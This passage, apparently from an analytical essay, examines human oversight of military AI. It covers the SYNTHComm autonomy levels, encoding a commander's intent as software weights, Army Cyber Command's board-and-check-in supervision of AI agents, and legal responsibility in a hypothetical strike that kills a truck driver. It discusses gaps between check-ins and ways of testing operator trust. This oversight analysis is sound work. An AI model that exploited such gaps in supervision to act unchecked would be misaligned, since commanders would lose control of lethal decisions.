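Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose a different way to divide the work, which they call Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm). *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers data and a person decides. At the highest, software acts by itself in complex situations, and people influence it only through policy, testing and limits set beforehand.

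Commanders would choose the level based on the mission and the risk. A person would have to approve dangerous steps, the software would show the basis for its output, and a log would record decisions. At the middle level, where software carries out limited tasks under supervision, Annett and Giordano think passive monitoring is not enough and want mandatory reviews.

Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* argues that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because software may already have decided where forces go and which targets matter most. Since approving every step would be too slow, it recommends that engineers build the commander's intentions into the software as limits and weights, so that human choices guide each step.

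They describe this with an idea from signal processing. An equaliser can turn down a recording's high notes without changing the low ones. Similarly, the model separates a system's behaviour, A(*f*), into slow parts, such as lasting objectives, and fast parts, such as reactions to a sudden threat. A weighting function, W(*f*), then strengthens or weakens each part to produce the behaviour the commander wants, S(*f*). Near a town, for example, the commander might give fast reactions a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.

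It isn't clear how this would work in a weapon. A system either fires or doesn't, and 30 per cent compliance with a rule against hitting schools would be unacceptable. The article also uses S(*f*) for the final behaviour in one place and for "supervisory constraints" in another, which makes the model harder to follow. Annett and Giordano are working on a version that uses fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, but they report no test.

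The penalty for delay in the coastal case expresses part of the commander's intent as a number. The commander says, "Don't rush if the launcher isn't going anywhere", and somebody turns that into a penalty of three points a minute for a moving vehicle and one point a minute for a parked one. This is specialist work, and mistakes can go unnoticed. For example, the software might treat a launcher as parked when it has only stopped at a junction.

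The commander has to check the translation, and examples are easier to check than settings. The specialist could replay old cases and ask whether the commander agrees with each of the software's choices. If the commander would disagree with 10 per cent of them, ten cases have a 65 per cent chance of revealing at least one disagreement, and 30 cases have a 96 per cent chance. The commander needs to set aside time for this but doesn't need to understand the code.

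### Oversight of AI agents in autumn 2026

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends Army networks, divides the job between staff and a board. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that staff work with AI agents and watch them do routine tasks, while the board sets the agents' permissions, including whether they may do a task unsupervised. Each agent has the same defined work role as a human and gets training for it. In October 2026 the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all its agents' work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

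This uses scarce expertise sensibly, because the board can examine a task once instead of approving it thousands of times. But the agент teams check in with their human team daily, and an agent could do a lot between check-ins. Eubank doesn't make clear whether anyone approves each action.

The speed of the agents makes the question more important. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking that work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person would need twelve and a half days to check two days of output, so the command would need about six people to keep up with one agent. It could instead check only a sample, or let the agent work alone on tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

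The Air Force was more worried about whether people would use AI agents at all. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is a poor goal by itself, since crews were comfortable with Patriot in 2003, when it shot down friendly aircraft. A better measure would be whether airmen accept an agent's work more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The Air Force could test this by planting errors in the agent's work.

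### Who answers for a mistake?

Dividing the expertise also divides the responsibility. Suppose a specialist learns that the coastal crew's software has been missing launchers, and on Monday lowers the threshold for labelling an object a launcher from 91 per cent probability to 40. On Thursday the software gives an object a 45 per cent chance of being a launcher, so the screen shows "launcher". The commander has told crews to deal with each recommendation within ten seconds. The battle manager accepts this one, and the commander gives the order to fire. The object is a fuel truck, and the missile kills its driver.

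The software put the probability that the object was a launcher at 45 per cent, so it was more likely to be something else. But the specialist thought the battle manager would check the picture, the battle manager thought "launcher" meant a near-certain identification, and the commander thought both had done their jobs.

The law of war assigns duties to people, not software. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The commander clearly decided on the attack, and the battle manager arguably helped plan it. It is much less clear that the specialist planned an attack by changing a setting three days earlier.

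The protocol also requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Its wording doesn't restrict this duty to commanders. A specialist who recognises a decoy or a civilian vehicle and has the power to suspend the attack may therefore have a legal duty to do so. Giving AI operators that power would make their role more useful but also increase their responsibility.

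None of the three has necessarily committed a crime. An honest mistake usually isn't a war crime, even when it kills a civilian. A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about, but that rule doesn't apply if no subordinate committed a crime. The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces no matter who chose the setting, so the gap in responsibility mostly concerns individuals.

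Some legal scholars respond by looking for human judgment throughout a weapon's life, instead of at the moment of attack. Designers decide what the system can do, commanders decide when to use it, and operators guide it, watch it, approve updates and stop it. This view describes the coastal case more accurately, because the decisive choice was to change the threshold on Monday. Annett and Giordano likewise want responsibility to cover the people who configure a system.

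The danger is that when many people share responsibility, none of them feels responsible. Annett and Giordano list this as the main risk at their fourth level, where software chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission. Sharing responsibility can also reduce checking. If two people each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 96 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only half, together they catch 75 per cent, less than the 80 per cent one careful person would catch alone.

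Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The Patriot crew that an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting a missile in flight may be an example. An AI operator could easily become another, because the job title suggests that they control the AI, even if the commander set the pace and a contractor trained the model.

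It seems fairest to hold people responsible for what they could reasonably have known and changed. The specialist should be responsible for testing the new threshold and telling the crew about it. The battle manager should be responsible for looking at the picture, if there was time. The commander should be responsible for knowing that somebody had changed the software, and for the ten-second rule, since only the commander could have given the others more time. A commander who understands nothing about thresholds can't meet these responsibilities properly, however good the specialist is.

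A decision log would help establish who did what. It could record that the specialist changed the threshold on Monday, that the screen didn't show the 45 per cent figure, and that the battle manager accepted after six seconds, but not whether the battle manager spent those six seconds looking at the truck.
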